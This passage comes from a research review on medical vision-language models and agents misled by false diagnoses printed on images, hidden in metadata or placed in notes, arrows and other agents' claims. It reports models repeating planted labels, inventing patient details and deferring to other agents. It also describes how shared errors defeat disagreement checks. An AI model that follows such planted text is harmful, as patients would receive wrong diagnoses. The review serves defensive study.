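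Besides the diagnosis and a confidence score, the models had to give the patient's age, sex, skin type, and family and personal history of melanoma, as well as the lesion's size and location. Average accuracy on these seven items was 45.9% on clean images and 44.3% on images with a false word, while diagnostic accuracy fell by 59.5 percentage points. A doctor would have received a wrong diagnosis with a believable description of the patient, and nothing in the description would have contradicted the diagnosis.

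Part of the explanation is that the word was irrelevant to those items, since "benign" does not indicate whether a lesion is on an arm or a leg.

Another explanation is that many of the answers did not come from the image. Güler and colleagues deliberately included items that a close-up of a mole cannot show, such as family history, to test whether the models' answers would indicate this. The models filled them in anyway. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) gave the same three model versions a short description of the patient and no image, and they still named diseases. Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed melanoma in nearly every reply to a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", but the effect disappeared when the question said "skin lesion" instead.

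The stable items are weak evidence that the models still saw the lesion correctly, because an answer that doesn't depend on the image can't get worse when the image is altered. The form had no fields for the lesion's colours, borders or symmetry, where a conflict with the diagnosis would have shown. In the surgical study, where the models had to describe such details, the descriptions changed along with the verdict.

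The same shift may have occurred here. The share of lesion size estimates within 2 millimetres of the true value fell from 60.5% to 53.2%, the only statistically significant change among the seven items. Melanomas tend to be larger than ordinary moles, and a close crop gives little sense of scale, so the models may have adjusted the size to fit the diagnosis. If so, "malign" should have raised their estimates and "benign" lowered them. The study reports only how often the estimates were right, so it can't confirm this.

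### How a word in the metadata could reach the model

The metadata result is the strangest in the study because the word did not appear in the image. Either all three companies' services passed the word to the model, or something else in the experiment did.

A service could do this by copying some of the file's data fields into the prompt as text, or the model could open the uploaded file with a software tool and read the fields itself. The researchers used the websites' default settings, so features such as memory of earlier chats may also have been active, and a word from one upload could then have influenced the model's response to the next.

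Simple experiments would narrow down the cause. Researchers could write a random code word into the metadata and ask the model to repeat it, or save the picture again without its metadata and see whether the diagnosis improves. They could also send the same files through the companies' programming interfaces, where a developer has more control over what reaches the model. If the word had no effect there, the website would be the likely cause.

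The result matters to hospitals even though the mechanism is unknown, because a person looking at the image would see nothing wrong and software that searches the pixels for text would find nothing. But a hospital can block this route completely by deleting unneeded fields before it sends an image to the model, which is much easier than removing a word from the picture.

### What an accuracy of zero measures

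Güler and colleagues call their result an upper bound because whoever planted the word had to know the true diagnosis to state the opposite.

On a question with two answers, a model that ignored the false word and guessed would be right half the time. To get every answer wrong, it has to follow the word every time. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on clean images and λ its label-following rate, the estimated share of cases in which it repeats the label instead of judging the image. If it judges the remaining cases as well as it does clean images, its accuracy with false labels is (1 − λ)*a*, and so

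λ = 1 − (accuracy with false labels) / *a*.

λ is about 97% (1 − 1.9/58.3) for GPT-5.4 with the word in the corner, 99% for Claude with the word in the metadata, and 100% for the other seven combinations. The experiment is therefore a good measure of how closely the models followed the label.

The number of patients who would get a wrong diagnosis depends on how many images carry a diagnosis and how many of those diagnoses are false. A model that always follows the label is right exactly as often as the labels are. If one image in 100 had a false label and the rest had none, Claude's overall accuracy would drop by only about 0.6 points. Güler and colleagues did not measure how common false labels are in practice.

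For missed cancers, however, the experiment is less of a worst case than the researchers suggest. Someone who wanted to hide melanomas could print "benign" on every image without knowing which lesions were melanomas. On these 52 images, a model that always followed the printed label would miss all 26 melanomas and get all 26 moles right, for an accuracy of 50%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini scored under 60% on clean images, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy might hardly notice the drop.

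The bound also does not extend to better models. A specialised system that classified nine in ten lesions correctly could lose more accuracy if it followed the label as often.

The skin study can't show whether a model that reads lesions well would follow a false label, because the models it tested showed so little skill on clean images. Gemini and GPT-5.4 each got 30 of the 52 clean lesions right by majority vote, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 70%, which includes plain guessing. Claude got 33 right, with an interval from 50% to 75%. (The paper's intervals are narrower because they treat three answers about the same lesion as three separate lesions.) Relying on the printed label is close to reasonable for a model with so little ability to classify the image. Many of the moles were atypical, which made the lesions harder than average, and the sample was less varied because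 it included no one with the two darkest skin types.

Text can also mislead a model in cases it could otherwise solve, as it did when Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged mutations on the pathology slides. *MC-CXR* (2026), a test with chest X-rays, looked only at decisions that models had got right from the image alone, and misleading notes reversed 78.1% of them. Weak diagnostic skill makes a model easier to mislead, but text does not seem to mislead only models that lack the skill.

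The answer format also favoured the printed word. The models had to choose "benign" or "malignant", and the word on the picture was practically one of those two answers. They had no option to say that the image was unclear or that the label and the lesion disagreed. Vohra found that models sometimes wrote in prose that the image was missing and still named a disease in the diagnosis field, so a form can hide uncertainty that free text would reveal. The skin models might have mentioned the odd label if the prompt had allowed it. Many real products use similar forms, though, and doctors can't use a warning that the form has no place for.

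The test used the consumer websites that patients and doctors without special software use, so it resembles what they do. But the companies can change the hidden instructions, file handling or model version at any time, and no one outside them can reproduce the conditions of April 2026. A hospital system that sends images to the same model by another route might behave differently, especially in how it handles metadata.

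The skin study's main omission is a test of the same lesion with the correct diagnosis printed on it, which would show how far a label can inflate a score. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) makes a similar comparison with brain scans. GPT-5.4 and a specialised model, Neuro-VL, described the same scan twice, once in response to a question that named the right disease and once to a question that named a wrong one, such as a stroke instead of a tumour. The false diagnosis was in the question rather than the image, but the design would be easy to adapt to printed words.

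### Models released since summer 2026

Published tests of false diagnoses printed on medical images do not yet seem to include the models released since the summer of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026), which erased lesions instead of adding text. It tested nine commercial VLMs, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, CT and brain MRI.

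The researchers used software to paint over the lesion with matching tissue in 219 images where it was visible. As a control, they painted over an area of the same shape elsewhere in the same image and left the lesion alone. The models then answered a question, such as whether the image showed a polyp, and could also refer the case. A model that relies on the lesion should change its answer after the erasure but not after the control edit. The researchers subtracted the share of "absent" answers and referrals on the control images from the share on the erased images. The result is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, and also for one that responds only to the editing itself.

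The new models answered correctly on 82.9% to 88.8% of the original lesion images, well above the clean scores in either of the false-label studies. Yet after the lesion was gone, they still reported it in 41.1% to 61.6% of images, and the difference from the control images was only 27 to 47 percentage points. They never reported a lesion in a blank grey image, so something in the lesion's surroundings, not the question alone, prompted the false findings.

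Erasing a lesion can leave traces, such as swelling next to a brain tumour, and reporting an abnormality would then be correct. Gurram and colleagues therefore had a radiologist and a gastroenterologist check 36 erasures, of which the two clinicians accepted 20. On those 20, the nine models still reported the lesion 43.3% of the time. The interval is wide (31.7% to 56.1%) because the sample is small.

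The researchers also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on pairs of this kind. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions while still answering 84.9% of the original lesion images correctly. But on pairs of unedited images from the same colonoscopy, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than the model they started from. Much of what it learned therefore applied only to edited images.

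In roughly half the cases, these models gave the same answer with the lesion gone. Accurate diagnosis of clean images is therefore weaker evidence that a model relies on the lesion and would keep its answer when a printed label contradicts it. The study doesn't measure whether the newest models would follow a false label, because none of its images had one.

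## Misplaced arrows and wrong notes on chest X-rays

The overlays in the brain and skin studies were words. Radiologists also mark X-rays with arrows, which point to something without naming it. Lee, Kim and Choi compared written cues with arrows in *MC-CXR*, an August 2026 benchmark of chest X-rays. Only the arrows are overlaid on the images. The misleading text is in the typed request, whereas the brain scans had radiology reports written on them.

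### Helpful and misleading versions of the same context

Radiologists normally read an X-ray together with the reason for the examination and any earlier reports, so a model that ignored all text would lose useful information. Lee and colleagues paired each kind of context with a misleading counterpart for the same X-ray to test whether models can use correct context and resist misleading context.

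The 240 cases come from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. For each case, a radiologist confirmed the main finding, correcting the collection's own label 26 times, and picked a plausible but wrong alternative. The model had to choose one of 12 answers, such as pneumonia, fracture or no finding. It answered once from the image alone and then again with one of these additions:

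- the doctor's reason for requesting the X-ray, in its original or a rewritten form
- a report on an earlier X-ray, also original or rewritten
- a preliminary note, which the radiologist either drew from the final report on the same X-ray or rewrote
- an earlier X-ray, either of the same patient or of another patient who had the wrong finding
- an arrow on the current image, pointing at the finding or somewhere else

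The rewritten texts suggested the wrong finding but kept details such as the side of the body and the severity. Only 163 images had a correctly placed arrow, because an X-ray with no abnormality cannot have one, and 199 had a misplaced arrow. Each of the 240 cases also had nine other versions, for a total of 2,522 tests per model.

The benchmark has two main measures:

switch-to-wrong rate = correct answers that the context turned wrong / all answers that were correct from the image alone

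context-aligned error rate = switches to the suggested finding / all switches to a wrong answer

Suppose a model reads 50 X-rays correctly, but adding false notes makes 30 of those answers wrong. If 24 of the 30 wrong answers match the disease named in the note, the first rate is 60% (30 of 50) and the second is 80% (24 of 30). A model that switched at random among the 11 possible wrong answers would pick the suggested one about 9% of the time.

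### What notes and arrows did to correct answers

Lee and colleagues tested ten models. Seven were open, including two built for medical images, and the other three were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Average of ten models | Correct answers lost, helpful version | Correct answers lost, misleading version | Share of the latter that named the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|
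| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Reason for the X-ray | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

A misplaced arrow overturned about as many correct answers as a rewritten earlier report did, but the new answers were spread over many findings. Multiplying the averages suggests that a false note moved roughly two-thirds of the correct answers to the disease it named, while a misplaced arrow moved roughly one in ten to the disease it was meant to suggest. All ten models showed the same pattern. With their results pooled, 74.6% of the switches caused by false text went to the suggested finding, compared with 17.6% of those caused by a misleading arrow or earlier X-ray.

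So words steer these models towards a particular answer, while arrows mostly make their answers less predictable. Models that read the same false note will tend to make the same mistake, whereas models misled by an arrow should disagree more often, which could make the error easier for a hospital to notice.

However, the arrows and the text are not quite comparable. An arrow at the base of a lung could mean fluid, infection or collapsed tissue, so a model could rely on it completely and still not name the disease the radiologist had in mind. Lee and colleagues themselves note that their visual cues may have been less specific than the text. A second radiologist checked 51 cases and agreed in all of them that the rewritten reasons and earlier reports suggested the wrong finding, but nobody checked the arrows this way. It would be fairer to compare an arrow with a note that names only a place,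 such as "see left lower lung".

VLMs also probably don't associate arrows with any single disease. The older COVID-19 detectors could learn to, because only the COVID-19 images in their training set had arrows.

### Correct answers that were partly luck

Given only the image, the models were right just 8.3% to 35.8% of the time. Llama 3.2 scored lowest, with 20 of the 240 X-rays right, the number expected from guessing among 12 answers. Its switch-to-wrong rate therefore mostly measures how often a change in the input turned a lucky guess into a wrong answer. Even for the best model, NV-Reason-CXR-3B, the rate is based on only 86 correct answers, and on fewer still in the arrow tests.

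The measure also counts correct answers that become wrong but not wrong answers that become correct. A model that guessed at random, and guessed again whenever the input changed, would lose 11 of every 12 correct answers while its accuracy stayed the same. This matters most for the surprising result that correctly placed arrows overturned 42.4% of correct answers.

Overall accuracy also counts the wrong answers that became right. Averaged over the ten models, it was 23.7% from the image alone, 22.0% with a correct arrow and 14.6% with a misplaced one. These figures cover somewhat different sets of X-rays, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that correct arrows made many right answers wrong but corrected nearly as many wrong ones, whereas misplaced arrows caused a substantial net loss. Notes had a much larger effect. Accuracy was 66.2% with a true note and 9.3% with a false one.

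Lucky answers are less of a problem for the comparison between text and visual cues. Among models that were right at least 20% of the time, Lee and colleagues found a gap of 55.9 percentage points between the two context-aligned error rates, compared with 57.0 for all ten models. Some lucky answers remain in that group, but the cues would have to affect them very differently from the other answers to produce so large a gap.

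Each model ran only once per test and had to answer with a single letter, so it could not report that the note and the image disagreed. The three commercial models also ran with minimal reasoning effort. More reasoning might help them detect a conflict, though it did not reliably help the models in the surgical study.

In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt on the 73 X-rays that GPT-5.5 had read correctly. Under the standard instruction, false notes overturned 56 of the 73 answers and false earlier reports overturned 40. Telling the model that the image was the primary evidence made almost no difference (55 and 42). Telling it to prefer the image whenever the context conflicted with it reduced the numbers to 30 and 27.

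The successful instruction may have worked better than a general reminder to look at the image because it gave the model a rule for the exact situation it faced. But false notes still overturned 41% of the correct answers. The pilot also left out the helpful versions, so GPT-5.5 may have discounted all text, including correct notes. The pilot did not include arrows.

### Other tests of arrows, circles and outlines

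Correctly placed marks helped in some other studies. In *Visual Prompt Engineering for Vision Language Models in Radiology*, Denner, Bujotzek and colleagues (2024) marked findings on chest X-rays with red arrows, boxes and circles, then had two contrastive encoders identify each finding. Both encoders had learned from figures in medical journals, where such marks are common. On one test set, the AUC of BiomedCLIP rose from 0.621 without a mark to 0.726 with an arrow and 0.775 with a circle. The marks still helped when the researchers shifted them by up to 25%.

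Some X-rays in that study had several findings, so the mark also showed which one the encoder should name. Marking a lung nodule's location did little to help BiomedCLIP classify it as malignant or not. The best mark raised the model's AUC only from 0.550 to 0.568.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed arrows, boxes and circles from 200 images in medical exam questions. Three models, including GPT-5.4-mini, lost between 3 and 4 percentage points of accuracy. Some other models often mentioned the marks in their explanations but did about as well without them, so mentioning an arrow doesn't necessarily mean a model relied on it.

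The appearance of a mark can matter as well as its position. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) changed only the style of the markers that showed which points in everyday photographs a question was about. Accuracy shifted by up to 21%, and changing the markers from red to blue reversed the ranking of two models. The arrow's appearance could likewise explain some of the lost answers in *MC-CXR*. Marks also seem to help less on medical images than on photographs. *Your other Left!* (2025) placed letters and coloured markers on organs to help GPT-4o and three other VLMs judge whether one organ was to the left or right of another, and found only moderate improvement.

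Park and Park (2026), in *When Prompts Mislead*, paired a correct mark with a false sentence that contradicted it. They asked FundusExpert-1B, a small VLM for eye photographs, whether each of 100 images showed bleeding or drusen (yellow deposits in the retina).

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 58% |
| Correct outline around the lesion | 75% |
| Outline and a true sentence | 85% |
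| Outline and a false sentence | 46% |
| Outline and a false sentence, with step-by-step reasoning | 36% |

The outline helped, but one false sentence more than cancelled the benefit. The model did not always follow the sentence, or it would have scored zero. It did worse when it reasoned step by step, recognising only 4 of the 50 cases of bleeding. Both researchers work for VUNO, whose software drew the outlines, and they did not check the outlines against an expert's. The result also comes from a single model with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

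### Why models follow the text

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) measured how much models rely on the text and how much on the X-ray. They asked eight VLMs whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, half of them normal, was abnormal. Then they replaced either the text or the X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, a method from their earlier *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025). The correct answer was still the original patient's diagnosis.

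| Share of correct answers | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching X-ray and text | 83% | 83% | 76% |
| X-ray replaced | 82% | 82% | 72% |
| Text replaced | 18% | 17% | 28% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved almost exactly as if it had received no X-ray. It was right 83% of the time from the text alone. Given the text of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, it was right 17% of the time, as expected if it relied only on the text. This drop means that at least four in five of its correct answers became wrong. The paper reports 66%, which appears to be the share of all cases that changed from right to wrong.

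Following the text is partly sensible, as it was with the notes on pathology slides. GPT-5 was right 67% of the time from the X-ray alone, so the text was more reliable for ordinary patients.

But the experiment may have made the text look more reliable than it is. Software derived the correct answers from the radiology reports, and the paper describes the text given to the models sometimes as a report and sometimes as the patient's history. If that text included the report's findings, it contained the answers used to score the models. Telling the models to prioritise the image made no meaningful difference, as in the GPT-5.5 pilot.

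In a second experiment, Restrepo and colleagues tested whether models follow whatever text they are given. They kept the correct text but added up to five invented older reports, on a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray. With all five added, accuracy fell from 79% to 66% for LLaVA 1.5 and from 85% to 71% for MedGemma 1.5, but only from 86% to 84% for GPT-5 and from 86% to 85% for Gemini 3 Pro.

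These reports were weak false hints, so the researchers' term "irrelevant" is not quite right. The earlier chest X-ray concerned the same part of the body, and the added reports were all normal if the patient's current X-ray was abnormal, and all abnormal if it was normal. The two strongest models resisted these hints well. Those models evidently follow text that seems to describe the image in question, such as a false note about the current X-ray, rather than any text they are given.

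Many models also make poor use of the image when no note competes with it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept the question fixed and exchanged the X-ray for another patient's. They tested five open VLMs on yes-or-no questions about MIMIC-CXR images:

- LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question, whatever the X-ray showed.
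- Mistral Small 4 changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite diagnosis, and 13.6% when it had the same one, so its changes hardly depended on the disease.
- Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 did use the image. They changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the diagnosis was the opposite, compared with 22% to 26% when it was the same.

The last three models kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray no longer supported those answers. The study's image classifier, which has no text to follow, kept 40% of its correct answers in the same test because it misread many of the new X-rays. The VLMs' result therefore reflects misreading X-rays at least as much as ignoring them.

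A model can score well on a benchmark despite this weakness. A version of MedGemma that received only the question was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the VLMs that also received the X-ray. On a set of questions in which every finding was present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered yes. On the questions that required the image, the best VLM beat it by only 10.4 percentage points in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical exams, where open models averaged 62.6% with the images and 54.0% without them.

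Notes may be so effective because a model that reads an X-ray poorly has little evidence with which to contradict them. Its developers may not notice that it reads poorly if they look only at benchmark scores. In the image-exchange study, the systems scored 50% to 73% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while two radiologists scored 82% and 86%. These results make the explanation plausible but do not test it directly, because none of the models was closed and none received a false note.

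Weak reading may also explain why correct arrows helped so little in *MC-CXR*, since an arrow helps only if the model's answer depends on what it points to. When Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the finding, Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 changed only 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers. The two radiologists changed 13% and 38% of theirs, because a disease often leaves signs elsewhere in the chest, so the models' low rates don't necessarily mean that they read the images poorly.

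## A skin cancer agent whose tools all read the same false text

Nearly all the tests so far questioned a single VLM. Developers are now building medical agents, in which a VLM uses other software over several steps and bases its answer on the results. Paul and colleagues tested one argument for agents, that their parts can check each other and catch earlier mistakes, on photographs of skin lesions with false labels written on them. Their agent did worse than the VLM alone, and its parts often agreed on the wrong answer.

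### How the agent works

The agent decides whether a lesion is cancer:

1. Segmentation software outlines the lesion.
2. The contrastive encoder BiomedCLIP turns the photograph into a vector and finds the five most similar photographs in a library of 1,609 with known diagnoses. The majority diagnosis among the five is the retrieval tool's verdict.
3. A VLM examines the photograph and the similar cases over several rounds of reasoning and tool use, then gives the final verdict.

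Paul and colleagues ran the agent with two open VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Med-7B, and averaged the results. They also compared two ways of retrieving similar cases, which differed only in the image given to the encoder. In whole-image retrieval, the encoder receives the entire photograph, shrunk to its input size, while in cropped retrieval the agent first crops the photograph to the lesion and a narrow margin.

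The main test used 344 photographs of 206 patients in Brazil, and an outside test used 309 photographs from Argentina. The researchers wrote a faint line of text over each lesion that contradicted its diagnosis. A cancer might be labeled "biopsy negative for carcinoma", and a harmless lesion "malignant lesion, carcinoma present". The researchers call these lines instructions, but the wording only states a diagnosis.

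### The most a disagreement check can catch

An obvious safeguard is to compare the retrieval tool's result with the VLM's and alert a doctor when they differ. The table shows how often this would have triggered an alert when the Brazilian photographs carried false text. Paul and colleagues report the 38%, 35% and 55%, and the other shares are approximate, calculated from their remaining figures.

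| Outcome | Whole-image retrieval | Cropped retrieval | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 19% | 23% | No |
| Only the tool wrong | 8% | 2% | Yes |
| Only the VLM wrong | 38% | 20% | Yes |
| Both wrong | 35% | 55% | No |

The check never catches a case in which both are wrong. If the lesion is cancer, the only wrong answer is "not cancer", so two wrong verdicts must agree. Let *t* be the share of cases in which only the tool is wrong, *v* the share in which only the VLM is wrong, and *b* the share in which both are. Of all the cases with at least one error, the check catches

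*R* = (*t* + *v*) / (*t* + *v* + *b*).

This is 46/81 (0.57) with whole-image retrieval and 22/77 (0.29) with cropped retrieval. No check that compares only two yes-or-no verdicts can do better on these cases.

The formula gives the check credit for cases in which the tool was wrong but the agent's final answer was correct. The check catches about 52% of wrong final answers with whole-image retrieval and 27% with cropped retrieval.

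The tool and the VLM were wrong so often that some of their errors would overlap even if they were unrelated. With cropped retrieval, the tool erred in about 57% of cases and the VLM in about 75%. Unrelated errors at those rates would coincide in 43% of cases, compared with the 55% observed. So the text caused shared errors mainly by raising both error rates, and less by making the two fail on the same photographs. In a mixture of clean and altered photographs, their errors would look much more strongly linked, since both would tend to fail on the altered ones.

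If the two parts were asked for a specific diagnosis, their wrong answers could differ. Paul and colleagues did not test this, although both collections cover six diagnoses. The benefit would probably depend on the wording of the false text. "Benign lesion" lets the two parts pick different harmless conditions, whereas "this is a seborrheic keratosis", another line used in the study, gives both the same wrong answer.

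### Why cropping made the tool easier to mislead

Text has much influence on the encoder only if the letters are at least 6 to 10 pixels high when they reach it. In one example, a melanoma photograph, the letters were 2.6 pixels high after software shrank the whole image, but 9.1 pixels high after it cropped the image to the lesion.

Once the encoder can read the words, the tool retrieves cases that match the words more closely than they match the lesion. With cropping, text denying cancer raised the share of non-cancers among the five retrieved cases by 37 percentage points, and text claiming cancer raised the share of cancers by 31 points. Without cropping, the increases were 10 and 8 points.

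The text also covered part of the lesion, but neutral text in the same place did not move the vector towards a diagnosis. Blurring and compressing the photographs moved BiomedCLIP's vectors almost as far as the false text did (0.30 compared with 0.36), but not towards the diagnosis in the text. A developer who measured only distance would have rated a blurred photograph and false text as similar problems.

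Cropping can also protect the agent. When the text was at the edge of the photograph, both parts were wrong in at most 9% of cases with either method, because cropping cut the text off and shrinking made it too small for the encoder. This figure excludes cases in which the VLM alone followed the text. Accuracy on clean photographs was almost the same for both methods, so these effects can't be seen from it.

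### Worse than the VLM alone

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

| Balanced accuracy | VLM alone | Agent, whole-image retrieval | Agent, cropped retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 0.741 | 0.766 | 0.772 |
| Blurred or compressed | 0.662 | 0.679 | 0.681 |
| False text | 0.384 | 0.270 | 0.247 |

The agent scored slightly higher than the VLM alone on clean and degraded photographs, but much lower on photographs with false text. Paul and colleagues also asked each question five times and measured the share of questions on which the system gave the same wrong answer at least four times. False text raised this share from 6% to 29% for the VLM alone and from 5% to 44% for the agent with cropped retrieval. The agent's increase was 1.7 times as large (39 percentage points compared with 23).

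The retrieved cases seem to account for most of the difference. When the researchers removed retrieval but kept the other tools, the share of consistently wrong answers fell from 44% to 31%, close to the figure for the VLM alone. A doctor who saw five similar photographs supporting the verdict would have had more reason to believe it, even though the false text had influenced which photographs were retrieved.

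The VLMs' stated confidence stayed high, averaging 0.86 with cropped retrieval. But their answers became less consistent, unlike those of the commercial models in Güler and colleagues' skin study, so repeating the question would have given some warning here, though far too little to catch the 44%.

### Looking for text instead of disagreement

A broader safeguard flagged a case if the verdicts differed or if simple image statistics, such as sharpness, looked unusual. The VLM then answered again without the retrieved cases, and the system withheld its answer if the VLM was inconsistent. With whole-image retrieval, consistently wrong answers fell from 38% to 16% of the cases answered, and the system still answered 82% of all cases. With cropped retrieval, they fell only from 44% to 40%, because the safeguard flagged just 11% of the cases in which both parts were wrong.

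A program that finds text in photographs worked much better. With its threshold set to flag 5% of clean photographs, it caught 83% of the altered ones. It also caught 87% of the cases in which both parts were wrong with cropped retrieval, which would reduce the number of such cases left undetected from 55 to about 7 per 100 altered photographs. The detector examines the same image as the other parts, but it only has to detect whether text is present, so what the text says about the lesion doesn't affect its result.

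The 5% false alarm rate could still be a burden. If one photograph in 1,000 had false text, the detector would raise about 60 false alarms for every altered photograph it caught. The detector is also suited to photographs that normally contain no writing. Ultrasound images nearly always have captions, so text in them is no reason for suspicion.

### How far the result reaches

The effect of cropping also appeared in the photographs from Argentina. Both parts were wrong in 49% of cases with cropped retrieval and 31% with whole-image retrieval, a gap of 18 percentage points, compared with 20 in Brazil. The agent still used the Brazilian library for these patients, so the comparison tests the effect on new patients and photographs, but not in a separately built system.

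Both VLMs have only about seven billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Larger language models resisted the sticky notes better in Westerhoff and colleagues' tests, but the much larger commercial models in the skin study followed almost every false word, so it is hard to predict how a stronger VLM would change the agent. If it ignored the text, the retrieval tool would often be the only tool that was wrong, and the disagreement check would catch those errors. The encoder matters too, and the agent used only BiomedCLIP, which the text influenced more than the other two encoders in the study.

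All the images were ordinary photographs of skin, and the main results concern faint text placed on the lesion. Biopsies had confirmed only 58% of the Brazilian diagnoses, although the agent's disadvantage was about the same among photographs of biopsied lesions. Very few patients had dark skin. The formula for the ceiling still applies to any two yes-or-no verdicts, but developers would have to measure the shares again for each system.

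At least one published agent has a similar design. *DermAgent* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a dermatology agent with seven tools and an automatic check for conflicts between its disease classifier and its search for similar cases. The classifier and the search use the same contrastive encoder, so text that shifted the encoder's output could mislead both at once. The agent distinguishes many diseases and consults other sources, which gives it more chances to notice a conflict. Liu and colleagues did not test it with false text. *CXReasonAgent* (2026), a paper on an agent for chest X-rays, warns that its agent may pass on incorrect results from its tools and that nobody has established whether it can detect them.

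### When several agents discuss a case

Other systems have several language models discuss a case and reach a joint decision. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) added a false passage to written patient records and measured how often correct answers changed to the answer the passage supported. With Meta's Llama model, this happened 52.2% of the time for a single model and 60.9% for a team. With Alibaba's Qwen model, it happened 28.7% of the time for a single model, and 26.8% and 21.7% for two kinds of team.

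Discussion helps when some agents have the right answer and can outvote or persuade the others, but here every agent read the same record. In the Llama teams, most agents agreed on a wrong answer for about one in five clean records and almost two-thirds of the altered ones. The supervisor model in the oncology study failed for the same reason.

The models could often recognise the false passage when they judged it separately. Sakib and colleagues took cases in which a system had followed the passage and asked the same model whether the patient's symptoms and test results supported it. The model rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of these cases. A defence based on this check removes unsupported judgments from the record before the system decides again, and it cut successful attacks to between 4% and 7%. The study used no images. In a written record, the false passage leaves the patient's findings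 intact, but a VLM would have to extract the findings from the same image that contains the false text.

An agent can also pick up an error from other agents without reading the false text itself. In *Agents Catching Agents*, Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) added watermarks, corner tags and side markers to chest X-rays. These changed a single Gemini model's answers little more than chance variation did. But when two other agents asserted a wrong reading, the model gave that reading for 97% to 100% of the 35 X-rays, compared with 40% to 46% when it answered alone. The X-rays came from only ten patients, but results on 183 images from another hospital were similar. A false alert from an automatic screening system also spread, but to a lesser extent.

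Asking the model again without showing it the other agents' answers exposed many of these errors. Between 77% and 88% of the cases this check flagged were real instances of a model adopting the other agents' answer. The check works because the X-ray still supports the right answer. It helps less in Paul and colleagues' agent, because the VLM still sees the false text on the lesion image.

How much a VLM trusts a tool's result may also depend on how the result is presented. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) gave four Claude models a false finding after they had answered a question about an image correctly. Claude Opus 5 abandoned its answer in 1 of 13 cases when the finding came from a tool, but in 10 of 13 when the prompt attributed it to a radiologist. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned its answer in most cases with either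 source. The sample is tiny, and the two messages differed in format as well as source. Still, a printed "biopsy negative for carcinoma" looks more like a colleague's note than a tool's output, so a model that resists faulty tools could follow it.

### Agreement as a warning signal

Discussion makes agreement less informative even when nobody has planted false text. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer written medical questions, read a joint summary of their analyses and vote again. The AUC for identifying wrong answers from disagreement fell from 0.62–0.69 before the discussion to 0.54–0.57 afterwards, little better than guessing. On US medical licensing questions, answers that were unanimous after discussion were right 81% to 94% of the time if the agents had agreed from the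 start, but only 58% to 63% of the time if they had begun with a two-to-one split.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend using the votes cast before the agents interact. In Paul and colleagues' agent, this would mean recording the VLM's verdict before it sees the retrieved cases. Their test without retrieval indicates how much that might help. With cropping, the share of cases in which both components were wrong fell from 55% to 38%. Much of the problem remained because each component had read the text independently.

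Models that vote independently can still agree on a wrong answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that 13% to 22% of unanimous first-round answers were wrong on three sets of medical questions, and 79% on the hardest set. Instructing the models to argue against their own answers changed none of the 746 unanimous answers tested. Showing them retrieved evidence against their answers overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong ones and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

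New evidence helps more than rereading the same evidence, and tools with different weaknesses can provide it. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, trained a chest X-ray agent to combine tools that fail on different patients, and it outperformed the best single tool. Those tools differed in design and training data, which helps with ordinary misreadings but may not help if all of them can read a false label. Pairing a VLM with an image classifier that was not trained to read text would be more promising. Paul and colleagues suggest using evidence from outside the image, such as a record of where the file came from or an earlier assessment by a doctor, but did not test this.

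## Detecting, masking or ignoring text before diagnosis

A hospital can try to keep false text from misleading a model by removing the text before the model receives the image. Most software that can do this was built for de-identification, the removal of anything that could identify a patient before a hospital shares its images. These tools catch most names and dates, but they often leave a printed diagnosis in place because it doesn't identify the patient.

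### Metadata, file names and display layers

A hospital might start by checking the DICOM field Burned In Annotation, which holds "YES" or "NO". The meaning of the value depends on who entered it. Under the current standard, DICOM (2026), software that cleans an image must remove burned-in text that identifies the patient and then set the field to "NO". An image marked "NO" can therefore still have "benign" in the corner. For *MIMIC-CXR*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) instead entered "YES" whenever OCR found any text. *MC-CXR* and several other chest X-ray studies use images from this collection.

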